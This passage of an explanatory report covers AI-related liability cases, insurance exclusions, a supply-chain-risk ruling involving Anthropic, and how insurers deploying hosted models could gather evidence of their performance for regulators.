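Courts start from the harm, so they may need to know very little about the model. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's incorrect answer about discounted fares. Jake Moffatt had asked about the fares after his grandmother's death, and the chatbot told him he could claim the discount after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Moffatt had kept a screenshot, and the tribunal awarded him damages of C$650.88 (about US$480) without asking whether the chatbot would give the same answer again. The insurer's estimate of $500 per case looks reasonable beside that award, although a flooded house would cost far more.

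The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. The airline had provided no information about how the chatbot worked. A deployer with test results, monitoring records and a history of corrections could at least argue that it had been careful, though it might still lose. The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that an assessment can be useful as evidence of care as well as for predicting losses.

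In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California is considering whether the supplier can be liable as well. Derek Mobley says that Workday's software screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 the judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to pursue the age claims together. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates.

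If Mobley's theory succeeds, suppliers will have a stronger reason to test their products for discrimination and share the results. Making a supplier liable doesn't release the employer that used its software, however. The evidence in such cases consists largely of rates, such as the shares of older and younger applicants that a system rejects. A deployer can calculate these from its own records, even if the system would score the same applicant slightly differently on another day.

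#### Insurance against the deployer's own losses

A deployer may be unable to pass the cost of wrong answers to its own insurer, because some insurers are excluding them. Verisk, whose standard policy wordings many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. A wrong promise of cover would more often fall under professional liability insurance. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for that type of insurance, which applies to any use of AI.

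American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting number must have been small, because few businesses used such systems in 2021. The report also found significant gaps in standard insurance policies, so a deployer should check the wording of its policy before counting on reimbursement.

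Specialist insurance like Armilla's requires the deployer to have measured its system's performance. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, a deployer without test results from both before and after the drop would struggle to prove its loss. About 140 independent tests of each version would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop that large, according to the formula used earlier to compare two versions.

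### A supplier's control as a security risk

In one US dispute, a supplier's power to change its model became a legal issue. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

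A month earlier, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The two courts were answering different questions, since a government can have a real reason to worry about a supplier's control and still break the law by punishing the supplier for its speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

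The ruling concerns military purchasing and creates no duty for an insurer. Its reasoning applies beyond Anthropic, though, because any provider of a hosted model can influence the model after a customer has assessed it. The Pentagon could respond by excluding a supplier, but most deployers who switched suppliers would face the same problem with the next one, unless they ran an open model themselves.

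### Can deployers obtain the evidence?

The insurer can produce some of the evidence that regulators want without anyone's help, but other parts are out of its reach:

| What regulators want | Where it appears | Can the insurer get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Results in the firm's own use | SR 26-2, SS1/23, Singapore's proposals | Yes, from tests and reviewed conversations |
| Logs of what the system did | EU AI Act | Yes for its own software, no for the host's filters and routing |
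| The design and development data of the supplier's model | SR 26-2 | Only what the provider publishes or agrees to share |
| Validation by the supplier to the firm's own standard | SS1/23 | Rarely, because the provider tests other uses |
| A new assessment after a significant change | EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001, OCC framework | Yes if the provider announces the change or the insurer detects it |

A regulator could defend the harder demands by arguing that a firm which can't get enough evidence about a model shouldn't use it for anything important. If enough customers insisted on better information, providers would have a commercial reason to supply it. This argument has some force for a large bank, which can negotiate or choose another provider. But a small insurer has almost no influence over a provider with millions of customers, and other insurers rent the same few models on the same terms.

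CRA suggests that small firms could pool their efforts through shared validation standards. Suppose 20 insurers use the same hosted model and each marks 390 answers before an update and 390 after it, about 20 hours' work each time. Together they would have 7,800 answers per version, enough to detect a rise in the average failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. No insurer could reliably detect a rise that small from its own 390 answers. Each would still need its own tests to measure its own failure rate, because the insurers' policies and prompts differ. Unless the provider told them when the update was coming, they would have to mark the first set of answers without knowing whether they would ever need it.
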